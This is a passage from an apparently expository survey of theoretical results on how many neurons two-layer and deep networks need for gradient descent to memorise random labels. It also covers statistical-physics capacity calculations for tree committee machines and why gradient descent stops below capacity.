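| Points m | c | Smallest k | (log m)^(k+2) | Smallest k for the ReLU | (log m)^(k+2) for the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 9 | 2 × 10^9 | 10 | 1 × 10^10 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 11 | 3 × 10^12 | 12 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 13 | 8 × 10^15 | 14 | 1 × 10^17 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 15 | 2 × 10^19 | 16 | 3 × 10^20 |

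For the running example, the formula gives at least 3 × 10^14 neurons, or about 3 × 10^16 parameters, ignoring constant factors. The older bound of m² gives 10^8 parameters. If the dimension grows with the number of points so that c stays at 2, m (log m)^13 is smaller than m² only when m exceeds about 10^22.

The theorem describes what happens as m and d go to infinity together. In that limit, the number of parameters grows more slowly than m^1.01, or m to any other power above 1, which no earlier proof had achieved for random points and common activation functions. A dataset of 10,000 points is still far from the limit. Going from 10,000 points to 100,000, with c fixed at 2, multiplies m (log m)^13 by about 180 and m² by 100.

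The figure of 10^16 parameters in the running example is an upper bound on what SGD needs, and a rough calculation for the ReLU with k = 4 gives a much smaller number. The interference is about 0.1, and the variance of the network's output around f(x_j) is about m/(a_3² dq), or 3,800/q. With 60,000 neurons, the total error has a standard deviation of about 0.27, which leaves about one wrong sign among the 10,000 points. That network has 6 million parameters, still 600 times the number of labels, but Daniely's function f is only one possible solution, and SGD could find a better one.

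A different argument removes almost all of the logarithms. In *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019), Fiat and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the squared error can train the linear model of a ReLU network to any target loss if

N ≥ (8‖X‖²/λ) log(m/δ)

Here X is the matrix whose rows are the points, ‖X‖ is its spectral norm, δ is the probability of failure, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limit matrix in Du and colleagues' proof. For random points, ‖X‖² is close to m/d, and Montanari and Zhong proved that λ stays bounded away from zero for most ratios of log m to log d. The bound then has the form (m/d) log m, with one logarithmic factor instead of 13.

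This bound can also replace the part of Daniely's proof that needs a high power k. At this width, the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own matrix is at least λ/2 with high probability. For any labels, there are then weights with squared length at most 2m/λ that fit them exactly, which is all the SGD bound requires. In the running example, ‖X‖² is about 121 and λ is about 0.09, so keeping the failure rate to 1% takes about 150,000 pairs of neurons, or 300,000 neurons. That is 30 million parameters, fewer than m² but 3,000 times the number of labels.

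### Restrictions

The proof requires both the points and the labels to be random. Most of it needs only points that are nearly orthogonal and spread over all directions, but the random walk argument depends on the random labels. Bubeck and colleagues point out that their own NTK network allows arbitrary labels. They add its neurons one by one, but do not consider this difference essential. The number of points must also stay below some fixed power of d, since the required k grows with c.

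A referee for Daniely's paper asked in what sense the result involves no over-parameterisation, given that Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky had already proved that a polylogarithmic width can be enough. Their result assumes that some function in the NTK's space separates the two classes with a margin. For m points with random labels, the weights that achieve outputs of size 1 have a length of order √m, so weights of length 1 achieve a margin of only about 1/√m. The width their result requires depends on the inverse of the margin, so it grows with the number of points.

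Daniely's starting weights differ from those of the standard scheme, Xavier initialisation, in which all the weights are independent and each output weight has a size of about 1/√q (0.1 for 100 neurons). His neurons come in mirrored pairs, and B can be very large. Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, calls this initialisation "far from standard" and says it makes training essentially equivalent to optimising the NTK.

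The output scale matters more than the pairing. Montanari and Zhong analysed a similar paired network with a smooth activation function and an adjustable factor α multiplying the output, where α ≈ 1 is the standard scale. Their convergence proof requires α to be at least of order m/√(qd). When the network has about m parameters, this minimum is of order √m, or about 100 in the running example. At the standard scale, the condition requires about m² parameters, as in the early proofs. They expect that this requirement comes from the method of proof and that later work will improve it.

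Training at this scale is lazy, so the features σ′(w · x)x keep their initial values. Twin neurons have the same features, so a network of q neurons has only qd/2 independent ones. By Cover's formula, a linear model with that many features can fit at most about qd random labels. This method therefore needs about 100 neurons in the running example even under ideal conditions, whereas the sign-pattern count, which applies to two-layer networks in general, rules out only networks with six or fewer neurons.

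Another referee for Daniely's paper suggested a small simulation to check how the error and the running time depend on d and q. The main text of the published version has no experiments. It leaves open whether the theorem holds for standard Xavier initialisation and whether it extends to deeper networks. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) studies deeper networks.

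## Later proofs with more ordinary training or weaker assumptions

Daniely's first theorem left open whether a network needs mirrored neurons and enormous output weights to train with about m/d neurons. In March 2020 Daniely partially answered this by showing that, after a single step of gradient descent, a two-layer network that starts from weights of ordinary size can memorise nearly as many random points as it has parameters.

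### One gradient step

In this theorem, each point has d coordinates drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, so its length is about √d instead of 1. The labels are still coin tosses. The output weights are fixed at ±1/√q, with roughly equal numbers of each sign. The starting hidden weights have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, which requires q ≤ d.

Training consists of one step that uses the gradient over all m points. The loss is a hinge loss with a larger target, max(0, log d − y h(x)), and the learning rate is m log(d)/d. If

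m ≤ dq / log⁴ d and q ≥ log⁴ d,

then, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, every point gets an output with the right sign and a size of order log d.

Before the step, the outputs are at most of order √(log d). This is below log d when d is large, so every point has a positive loss and contributes to the gradient with the same weight. Writing a_i for the sign of neuron i's output weight, the step changes that neuron's hidden weights by

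(log d / (d√q)) a_i [y_1 σ′(w_i · x_1) x_1 + … + y_m σ′(w_i · x_m) x_m]

Consider one point, x_k. Its own term in this sum changes w_i · x_k by about a_i y_k σ′(w_i · x_k) log d / √q, because x_k · x_k is about d. The output weight then multiplies this by a_i/√q, and the slope of the activation function multiplies it by σ′(w_i · x_k) once more. The sign a_i and the slope both appear twice, so neither can make the result negative, and all q neurons move the output towards the correct label. Together they change it by

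y_k log d × (the average of σ′² over the neurons)

For the absolute value function, σ(t) = |t|, the slope is always +1 or −1, so the change is y_k log d.

The other m − 1 points also move the weights, but x_k is independent of the weights they produce. Daniely shows that the matrix of these weights has a spectral norm of at most 3, so changing the input changes the output by at most a constant times as much. At a Gaussian point, the value of such a function is almost always within order √(log d) of its average, which here is of constant size. The interference is therefore of order √(log d), while the point's own contribution is of order log d. Ignoring constants, the point's own contribution is larger by a factor of about 2 for d = 100 and less than 4 for d = 1,000,000.

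The proof's bound on the spectral norm excludes the ReLU. If the slope σ′(w · x) has a nonzero average c, all the neurons move along one shared direction, the sum of all the points multiplied by their labels, and this shared movement alone has a spectral norm of about c log d √(m/d). For the ReLU, c is 1/2, so this norm is about 23 in the running example, while the proof allows 2. To first order, the movement adds interference of about 11.5 to the output at x_k, compared with a contribution of 2.3 from x_k itself. The same interference makes a single neuron fail when its weights are the sum of the labelled points. With the absolute value function, slopes of +1 and −1 are equally common, so the shared movement disappears. A ReLU network might still correct the interference in later steps, but the proof covers only one step.

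Since q cannot exceed d, the theorem applies to fewer than d² points. It also doesn't cover small dimensions, because q must be at least log⁴ d. With natural logarithms and no constants, both conditions can hold only when d is above about 5,500. For d = 100, log⁴ d is about 450, but at most 100 neurons can be perpendicular to one another. With 10,000 neurons in 10,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 13,900 points for 100 million parameters.

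The training is more ordinary than in Daniely's first theorem, but the network still stays near its starting point, with no neuron moving farther than about 1/log d of its own length. Daniely lists extensions to SGD, the ReLU, other kinds of points and other starting weights as open questions.

### Arbitrary labels, one pair of neurons at a time

Both of Daniely's proofs rely on random labels to make the interference cancel. Bubeck and colleagues removed the need for random labels with their NTK network, which they build in stages instead of training all at once.

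At each stage, they draw random weights u from the standard normal distribution and look at the current residuals r_j. They then add up the points for which a ReLU neuron with weights u is on, each multiplied by its residual:

v = the sum of r_j x_j over the points with u · x_j ≥ 0

Up to scale, v is the change that one gradient step on the squared error would make to a new neuron with weights u. Two ReLU neurons with nearly equal weights then compute v · x when u · x > 0 and 0 otherwise. This pair is the derivative neuron from the ReLU version of Baum's network.

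The sum of the new outputs, each multiplied by its residual, is exactly ‖v‖². The sum of the squares of the new outputs is at most ‖X‖²‖v‖², where X is the matrix whose rows are the points. Adding the new pair with a factor of 1/‖X‖² therefore lowers the sum of squared errors by at least ‖v‖²/‖X‖². On average over u, ‖v‖² is at least λ times the sum of squared residuals, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width matrix in Du and colleagues' proof. Each stage thus multiplies the expected error by at most 1 − λ/‖X‖², and after

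(‖X‖²/λ) log(1/ε)

stages the expected error is at most a fraction ε of its starting value.

This bound holds for any real labels, but the points must be well spread. They must not concentrate in a few directions, so that ‖X‖² stays of order m/d, and no two may have an inner product close to 1 or −1, so that λ stays away from zero. Random points on the sphere satisfy both conditions.

The bound on λ uses powers of the inner products, as Daniely's function f does. If no inner product between two different points exceeds γ, raising every entry of the matrix of inner products to the power k leaves the diagonal entries at 1 and reduces the others to at most γ^k. Once γ^k falls below 1/(2m), the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to less than 1/2, so every eigenvalue is at least 1/2. In the running example, where γ is about 0.5, γ^k is small enough from about k = 15. The ReLU's matrix is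 a sum of such powers with positive coefficients, so the high powers alone guarantee that λ is at least of order √(log(1/γ)/log m).

The network needs on the order of (m/d) log(1/ε) neurons, with another logarithmic factor from λ. In the running example, ‖X‖² is about 121 and λ is about 0.09. Reducing the expected sum of squared errors to 0.01 is enough to keep the risk of any wrong sign to 1%, and this requires ε = 10^−6. That takes about 18,600 stages, or 37,000 neurons and 3.7 million parameters. The bound from Fiat and colleagues gave 300,000 neurons for the same 1% risk.

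The procedure that achieves the smaller size fits each pair of neurons to the errors left by the earlier pairs and then leaves that pair unchanged, whereas SGD adjusts all the neurons together.

### When the linear model can fit every label

The staged network reduces the error without ever reaching zero. Montanari and Zhong showed that the linear model behind it, in which the hidden weights move slightly from random starting values, can fit any real labels exactly when

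m ≤ qd / (log qd)^C

for some constant C that they do not specify. Their points are uniform on the sphere, with m between a multiple of d and a fixed power of d.

The proof compares the matrix for q neurons with its infinite-width limit. Under the condition above, every eigenvalue of the finite matrix is within a small percentage of what the limit predicts, with a relative error of about √(m/(qd)), up to logarithmic factors. The smallest eigenvalue of the limit has a simple formula. Write the slope of the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials with coefficients a_0, a_1, a_2 and so on, and suppose that m lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). The smallest eigenvalue is then close to

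a_ℓ² + a_(ℓ+1)² + a_(ℓ+2)² + …

The low-degree terms form a polynomial kernel with fewer than m independent features, so they contribute nothing in some directions. The higher-degree terms involve high powers of the inner products, which are close to zero for different points, so their sum is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and raises every eigenvalue by about the same amount.

For the ReLU, the formula gives 0.25 when m is between d and d², and 0.091 when m is between d² and d⁴. The running example has exactly d² points, which the theorem excludes, but its λ of about 0.09 agrees with the second value.

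The theorem allows for unknown powers of log(qd), but the simulations in 20 dimensions showed no sign of them. The Jacobian there reached rank m almost as soon as qd reached m. Montanari and Zhong also fitted the linear model to labels from a smooth function plus noise, and the training error fell sharply to zero at the same threshold. The error on new points was largest near that threshold and fell when they added either neurons or data.

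They also proved an upper bound on m. Counting polynomial pieces gives such a bound for the ReLU but not for every activation function, and a sufficiently jagged one lets a few neurons fit any number of points. But if the weights have size at most L and the network gives more than half of the random labels the right sign by a margin of at least δ, then m is at most of order qd log(Ld/δ). So with weights and margins of reasonable size, no activation function can beat the linear model by more than logarithmic factors.

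Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, found the whole limiting distribution of the eigenvalues at the threshold itself. They let m grow in proportion to qd, and q in proportion to d, as in the running example with 100 neurons. They assume that the points have independent coordinates, which need not be Gaussian, and that the activation function has a continuous slope, which excludes the ReLU. The limiting distribution has the form of the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard description of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, applied to a second distribution that depends on the activation function.

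Their formula has no logarithms. When all the output weights have the same size, it implies that the bulk of the eigenvalues stays above

β² (1 − √(m/(qd)))²

where β² is the mean square of the slope after removing its constant and linear parts. With two hidden weights per point, this is about 0.086β². It suggests that the linear model can fit all labels as soon as qd exceeds m by any fixed percentage, but it stops short of a proof, because a limiting distribution ignores a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues. One eigenvalue at zero would be enough to make some labels impossible to fit.

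These results concern the matrix at the start of training. Montanari and Zhong still needed a smooth activation function, mirrored neurons and a large output scale to extend them to a trained network.

### Deep networks with about √m neurons

Bombari, Amani and Mondelli studied deeper networks in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*. Earlier proofs for deep networks required at least one layer with about m neurons for m points. But two adjacent layers of √m neurons have m weights between them, so 100 neurons per layer could in principle be enough for 10,000 points.

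Their main theorem bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix at ordinary starting weights, such as those from the He and LeCun schemes. The number of weights between the last two hidden layers has to grow faster than m log⁸ m, and no layer can be more than a constant factor wider than the one before it. When all the layers have similar widths, the smallest eigenvalue is of the same order as a typical diagonal entry, which is the largest order possible.

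The proof uses only the part of the Jacobian for the weights between the last two hidden layers. Each entry in a point's row is the output of a neuron in the earlier layer multiplied by a signal passed back through a neuron in the later one. Once the weights are fixed, the rows are independent because the points are. Bombari and colleagues subtract the average from each factor, show that this hardly lowers the smallest eigenvalue, and then apply a known bound for random matrices with independent rows. The points can come from many distributions, including Gaussian points, uniform points on a sphere or cube, and the outputs of certain image generators.

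As in the other proofs, the logarithmic factors are large at realistic sizes. For 10,000 points, log⁸ m is about 52 million, and its square root raises the width from 100 neurons per layer to about 720,000, before any constants.

Bombari and colleagues needed unusual starting weights to prove that gradient descent reaches zero loss. They mirror the neurons of the last hidden layer and multiply the variance of the output weights by d³m². In the running example, this makes the output weights 10 million times larger, which requires a smaller learning rate. The proof also requires an activation function whose slope changes smoothly, which excludes the ReLU.

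In their experiment, however, Bombari and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks on random inputs and targets, using ordinary starting weights and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. The final loss fell from 1 to 0 when the layers reached a width of order √m. They consider the restrictions on the activation function and the layer widths purely technical.

### The ReLU with ordinary starting weights

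In a two-layer ReLU network with output weights of ordinary size, the hidden weights have to move farther than in Daniely's first theorem, so more neurons switch on or off during training.

*Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks* (Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022) covers ReLU networks that start from LeCun's weights and have both layers trained by SGD, with batches of any size. The points are random on the sphere, and d is at most m. The proof requires Õ(m^1.25) neurons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 neurons and 10 million parameters for the running example, or 1,000 parameters per label.

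The proof first shows that the loss falls exponentially under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It then shows that SGD stays close to the gradient flow path if the learning rate is small enough, but the theorem gives no explicit limit. According to Polaczyk and Cyranka, the explicit limits in other proofs for ReLU networks are at most of order 1/m², far below the rates used in practice.

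Their method cannot reach m/d neurons. The guaranteed training speed comes from the output weights and depends on the smallest singular value of the matrix of hidden outputs, which has one row per point and one column per neuron. With fewer neurons than points, that value is zero and the guarantee disappears. In the running example, a minimal network has 10,000 hidden weights, but the proof uses only the 100 features produced by its 100 neurons.

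Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, also trains both layers, but allows them different learning rates. The points are drawn uniformly from the sphere, the labels are arbitrary, and the starting weights are of order 1. With equal learning rates, gradient descent reaches a global minimum if q exceeds both m and (m/d)⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

The condition on (m/d)⁴ prevents too many switches overall, and the condition on m prevents a smaller number of switches from concentrating on a few points. In the running example, the first condition is stricter and requires 10^8 neurons, compared with 10^10 for Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's ReLU bound. When the output weights learn more than about 1 + m/d times as fast as the hidden weights, the only remaining condition is q > m.

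For LeCun's starting weights, Razborov's condition requires q to exceed both m and m²/d. In the running example this is a million neurons, ten times as many as Polaczyk and Cyranka need, but Razborov's bound is better when d is larger than about m^0.75.

### Fewer neurons for easier data

Some proofs need far fewer neurons than m/d because they assume much more about the data. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) showed in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that gradient flow trains a ReLU network to zero error with only about 4 log(m/δ) neurons, where δ is the probability of failure. For 10,000 points and a failure probability of 1%, that is 56 neurons.

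Their argument requires every point to have at least one neuron that is active on it and whose output weight has the same sign as its label. A random neuron satisfies both conditions with probability 1/4, so all q neurons miss a given point with probability (3/4)^q, and a number of neurons logarithmic in m is enough to cover every point. If the points are almost orthogonal, fitting one barely affects the others, so each point keeps such a neuron throughout training and the loss continues to fall.

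Random points are this close to orthogonal only when d is at least a constant times m². Ten thousand points would need about 100 million dimensions, so the 56 neurons would have more than 5 billion weights. In 100 dimensions the theorem covers only about 10 points. A single linear neuron can fit the labels when d is at least m, so the result is about training rather than storage capacity.

The starting weights can have any scale, so training need not be lazy, but each output weight must be at least as large as the length of its neuron's hidden weight vector. Dana and colleagues note that PyTorch's default settings do not satisfy this condition, and they give an example in which training fails without it.

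The polylogarithmic width in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) also depends on easier data, because the paper assumes that the NTK separates the two classes with a margin γ. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and proves that gradient descent on a ReLU network of polylogarithmic width has an error on new data of order 1/(mγ²), which is almost optimal. The "minimal width" in that paper's full title applies to data with a clear pattern.

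The margin γ for random labels is of order 1/√m, so mγ² does not grow with m and the bound on new data gives no useful guarantee. No valid bound could, because random labels cannot be predicted better than chance.

### ReLU, standard weights and SGD together

No published proof appears to combine the ReLU, standard starting weights and plain SGD with a network of about m parameters. Polaczyk and Cyranka come closest. Their proof covers all three but needs about m^1.25 neurons, when m/d might be enough. Daniely's first theorem uses the ReLU and SGD and has the right growth rate, but it doesn't use the standard starting weights. The one-step theorem uses nearly standard starting weights, but neither the ReLU nor SGD.

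Montanari and Zhong's eigenvalue bound removes one possible obstacle, since it applies to ReLU networks of close to the minimum size with random hidden weights. No one has yet proved that the features stay good enough while the weights move as far as they do at the standard scale.

The sizes below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the main term.

| Result | Points | Labels | Activation | Starting weights | Algorithm | Neurons |
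|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely, first theorem | uniform on the sphere | coin tosses | ReLU and most others | mirrored, very large output weights | SGD | m/d |
| Daniely, one step | Gaussian, m below d² | coin tosses | average slope of zero, so not ReLU | orthogonal | one full gradient step | m/d |
| Bubeck and colleagues, NTK network | well spread | any real | ReLU | random | pairs added in stages | (m/d) log(1/ε) |
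| Montanari and Zhong | uniform on the sphere | real | smooth | mirrored, large output scale | gradient flow | m/d |
| Bombari and colleagues | many random distributions | real | smooth | mirrored last hidden layer, very large output weights | gradient descent | √m per layer, deep networks |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | random on the sphere | real | ReLU | LeCun | SGD | m^1.25 |
| Razborov | uniform on the sphere | any real | ReLU | all of order 1 | gradient descent | the larger of m and (m/d)⁴ |
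| Dana and colleagues | nearly orthogonal, d at least m² | real, not zero | ReLU | output weights at least as large as hidden ones | gradient flow | log m |
| Lei and colleagues | separable by the NTK with a fixed margin | two classes, not random | ReLU | random | gradient descent | a power of log m |

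## The exact capacity of a simplified two-layer network and where gradient descent stops

The proofs for SGD give growth rates, and the constants and logarithms they leave out can exceed 1,000 in the running example. Statistical physicists have calculated the constant for a simplified two-layer network in the limit of infinite size. With ReLU neurons, such a network can memorise at most about 2.65 random points per weight. Gradient descent on the same network stops well below that figure.

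### Gardner's question

In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how much of the space of weights fits a given set of labels. With each neuron's weight vector held at a fixed length, V is the fraction of weight settings that label every point correctly. Each new point rules out the settings that misclassify it, so V shrinks as points are added. In a very large network, V is almost certainly positive when the load α, the number of points per weight, is below a sharp capacity threshold α_c, and almost certainly zero when α is above it.

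The average of V over data sets is exactly 2^(−m) for a network of any size, because a random label matches any fixed network's output half the time. This average therefore does not reveal the threshold. Above the threshold, it comes entirely from the rare data sets that the network can fit. The average of ln V gives the typical volume.

Logarithms are hard to average, so Gardner used the replica method, which starts from the identity

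ln V = the limit of (V^n − 1)/n as n goes to 0

When n is a whole number, V^n is the fraction of all groups of n weight settings, called "replicas", in which every replica fits all the labels. If the points are Gaussian, the probability that all n replicas classify a new point correctly depends only on their overlaps, which are the cosines of the angles between pairs of weight vectors. Averaging over a huge weight space therefore reduces to finding the overlaps that contribute most. The last step, which has no general mathematical justification, sets n to 0 in the formula found for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

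For a single neuron, the calculation assumes that any two randomly chosen solutions have the same overlap. This overlap rises with the load and reaches 1 at the threshold, where the solutions have shrunk to a point. If every output must have the right sign and a size of at least κ, measured in standard deviations of the output, the threshold is

1/α_c = the average of max(0, z + κ)² over a standard normal z

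At κ = 0 the average is 1/2 and α_c is 2, which agrees with Cover's count. At κ = 1 the capacity falls to 0.52 points per weight. Unlike Cover's argument, the method also applies to networks with hidden layers.

### The tree committee machine

The simplified network is the tree committee machine. It divides the d inputs into q equal blocks, and each hidden neuron sees only its own block. Writing z_i for the block that neuron i sees, the output is

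h(x) = (1/√q) × [u_1 σ(w_1 · z_1) + … + u_q σ(w_q · z_q)]

The output weights u_i are fixed at ±1, and only the hidden weights vary. Each w_i has d/q entries, so the network has d weights and the load is m/d. A tree machine with 10,000 weights and 100 neurons takes 10,000-dimensional inputs and gives 100 of the dimensions to each neuron. In the calculation, d goes to infinity first and q afterwards, so every neuron receives a very large number of inputs.

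Because the blocks do not overlap, the inputs to different neurons are independent, and the output is a sum of many independent terms. By the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian. If two weight settings have overlap r, the covariance of their outputs is

Δ(r) = the covariance of σ(a) and σ(b), for standard normal a and b with correlation r

The formula for V is then the same as for a single neuron, except that Δ(r) replaces r in the part that concerns the data. Under the assumption of equal overlaps, this gives a short expression for the capacity at zero margin:

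α_c = 2 × (mean square of the slope σ′) / (variance of σ)

The numerator measures how much a small change in the weights can change the outputs, and the denominator measures how large the outputs are. For σ(t) = t, both are 1 and the capacity is 2. For the ReLU, the mean square slope is 1/2 and the variance is about 0.341, so the capacity is 2.934.

Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina (2019) obtained this value in *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks* and found that it stays finite however many neurons the network has. They also showed that the assumption behind it fails before the load reaches the threshold.

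### Why better approximations lower the answer

For the ReLU, the assumption of equal overlaps becomes inconsistent at a load of about 1.72. Above that load, solutions fall into groups, and two solutions from the same group resemble each other more than two from different groups. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. The simplest version, one-step breaking, uses one overlap within groups, another between them, and a number that sets how likely two solutions are to share a group. Further steps put groups inside groups, and with infinitely many steps the overlap can take a continuous range of values.

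Each step can lower the estimated capacity but never raise it. When n goes to 0, the maximum over contributions becomes a minimum, so ln V is the minimum of a formula over all allowed patterns of overlaps. Equal overlaps are a special case of the one-step pattern, which is a special case of the two-step pattern, and so on. Each step therefore minimises over a wider set of patterns, which cannot raise the minimum, so the estimated volume vanishes at the same load or a lower one.

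Baldassi and colleagues calculated a capacity of 2.664 for the ReLU network with one step of replica symmetry breaking. This corrected their first published value of 2.92, which was wrong because their numerical solver had settled on the solution with equal overlaps.

Annesi and colleagues used 100 steps, which comes close to the continuous limit. The equations are difficult to solve numerically at the threshold, where the largest overlap reaches 1, so they computed how fast ln V falls as the required margin increases. This rate grows without limit as the load approaches α_c, and its inverse falls to zero along a straight line, which they extended to find α_c. Their calculations and earlier work on the physics of jammed particles support the straight line, but nobody has proved it.

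| Activation | Load at which equal overlaps fail | α_c, equal overlaps | α_c, one step | α_c, full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

Erf is a smooth S-shaped function like tanh, and Swish is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. One step comes within about 0.5% of the full result in every case. At capacity, these networks store between 2.3 and 2.65 bits per weight.

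### Random sets and worst sets

A ReLU tree machine has a capacity of 2.65 points per weight, so one with 10,000 weights should fit about 26,500 random points. This seems to break Sontag's bound, under which a network with 10,000 parameters cannot memorise every set of 20,002 points.

But Sontag's bound concerns the worst sets of points, whereas the capacity threshold requires only that the network memorise almost all random data sets. The network can fail on a tiny fraction of the 2^m labellings without affecting α_c.

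In d dimensions, a single neuron can fit every labelling of d points but not of d + 1. When d is large, it can still fit almost every random labelling of 1.9d points.

The threshold does imply something about the VC dimension, the size of the largest set the network can shatter. By a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a network with VC dimension D can produce at most

binom(m, 0) + binom(m, 1) + … + binom(m, D)

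labellings of m points. When m is larger than 2D by any fixed percentage, this is a vanishing share of 2^m, so the network almost never fits coin-toss labels. The capacity is therefore at most twice the VC dimension. If the figure of 2.65 is right, some sets with about 1.33 points per weight must exist on which the ReLU tree machine can produce every labelling.

### Threshold neurons store more as the network widens

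The capacity stays finite because the ReLU changes gradually. If two weight settings have an overlap of 1 − ε, with ε small, the variance of the difference between their outputs is proportional to ε. For neurons that output +1 or −1, the variance is proportional to √ε, which is much larger, so tiny changes in the weights can still alter many outputs.

The simplest approximation, which assumes equal overlaps, puts the capacity of a wide tree machine of such neurons at √(72q/π) points per weight, where q is the number of neurons. That is about 48 for 100 neurons, which exceeds a limit that Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin established, so the approximation fails badly here.

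In *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations* (1995), Monasson and Zecchina found slower growth by counting the internal representations of the data. An internal representation lists every hidden neuron's output on every point, and the weight settings that produce it form a single convex region. A parity machine multiplies the ±1 outputs of its hidden neurons to get its label. At load α, the solutions of a wide parity machine fill about (q/2^α)^d such regions. Each additional point per weight halves q/2^α, and the regions run out when α reaches log₂ q.

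For the committee machine, whose hidden neurons vote by majority, the same method gives

α_c ≈ (16/π) √(ln q)

Monasson and Zecchina expected these loads to equal the true capacities in wide networks. At small widths the committee formula is far too high. For three neurons it gives 5.3 points per weight, while a one-step replica calculation gives about 3.

The extra capacity depends on weights of unlimited precision. A network whose weights are all +1 or −1 can store at most one bit per weight. Baldassi and colleagues calculated a capacity of 0.947 points per weight for wide tree machines with threshold neurons and 0.904 for those with ReLU neurons.

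### Where gradient descent stops

Annesi and colleagues tested whether training finds the solutions that the calculation predicts, using ReLU tree machines with 100 neurons and 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 weights. They ran gradient descent for at most 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 1, and rescaled the weights to their fixed lengths after every step. The loss was cross-entropy, a smooth penalty for wrong or barely correct outputs. The share of successful runs fell from nearly all to nearly none over a range of loads that lay entirely below 2.65 and narrowed as the networks grew.

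Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, trained a ReLU tree machine with 1,000 weights and 50 neurons for about 10 million steps on the full data set. It memorised up to about 1,800 points, a load of about 1.8 points per weight, which is 68% of the 2,650 points that the capacity formula allows.

Both experiments used networks far smaller than the theory assumes. With 50 neurons and 1,000 inputs, each neuron receives only 20 inputs, and the capacity of such a network may differ somewhat from 2.65. Training also slows sharply near its limit, so the load it reaches depends on how long it runs. But the drop became steeper in larger networks and did not move up to the threshold, so small size alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

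Annesi and colleagues found a shortfall in a second model, the negative perceptron, a single neuron with a negative margin κ. A point counts as fitted even if its output has the wrong sign, provided it is wrong by no more than |κ|. When κ is zero or more, the weight settings that fit the data form a convex set, and simple algorithms can find one all the way up to capacity. A negative margin makes the set non-convex. With κ = −0.5 and κ = −1.5, gradient descent again stopped below the exact threshold, even after 2 million steps.

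### The overlap gap

A popular explanation for such failures concerns the shape of the set of solutions. If the overlap between two randomly chosen solutions never falls within some range, but can fall on either side of it, the typical solutions have an overlap gap and form separate clusters.

For the negative perceptron, Annesi and colleagues mapped the margins and loads at which typical solutions have such a gap. Researchers had already proved that where there is no gap, an algorithm called incremental approximate message passing finds solutions all the way to capacity. Gradient descent fell short of capacity both with and without a gap, so something else must explain the shortfall, at least where there is no gap.

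The reverse inference also fails, because an algorithm need not find a typical solution. In a single neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1, typical solutions are isolated at every positive load, so moving from one to another requires flipping a sizeable share of the weights. Algorithms still find solutions at moderate loads, but these belong to rare, dense clusters. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves that algorithms whose output changes little when the data change little cannot reliably find the isolated ones.

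A stronger condition does rule out many algorithms. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, describe the overlap gap property, under which no pair of solutions at all, typical or not, has an overlap in the forbidden range. (A more general version considers groups of several solutions.)

The proof that this makes stable algorithms fail changes the data a little at a time until they form a data set independent of the original. A stable algorithm's solution also changes in small steps, from the original solution to one far from it. Its overlap with the original solution must therefore enter the forbidden range at some step, which is impossible if the gap covers solutions to all the data sets on the path.

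The property still does not guarantee that a problem is hard for every algorithm. Systems of equations that involve only sums of bits can have such a gap, but Gaussian elimination solves them easily.

For the neuron with ±1 weights, physicists conjecture that the stronger property appears only above a load of about 0.77, while the capacity is 0.833. Benedetti and colleagues studied a neuron whose output switches between +1 and −1 as its input grows, like a square wave. As the switching becomes faster, the capacity approaches 1 and the load at which the property appears approaches zero. Solutions then exist at almost every load that one bit per weight allows, but stable algorithms can't find them at almost any of these loads.

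Annesi and colleagues suggest that gradient descent moves toward highly atypical solutions in networks with real-valued weights as well, and that it stops finding solutions where those become inaccessible. They left open whether a better algorithm could get closer to the threshold.

Zambon and colleagues studied the solutions that gradient descent found at a load of 1.8. Any two of them had an overlap of about 0.6, and the loss rose along the direct path between them. A method that let two solutions drift towards each other found winding paths on which every label stayed correct. These paths ran through a narrow central region, so gradient descent's solutions sit on something like spikes around a core. A method that explores the weights at random got stuck on these spikes at a load of 1.8 but not at 0.2, where the loss also no longer rose along the direct paths between low-loss solutions.

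### Fully connected networks

In an ordinary two-layer network every neuron sees every input. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation for this case, again with fixed output weights of ±1 and with far more inputs than neurons. The load is now m/(qd). Capacities per weight are higher than in the tree machine for the ReLU and erf:

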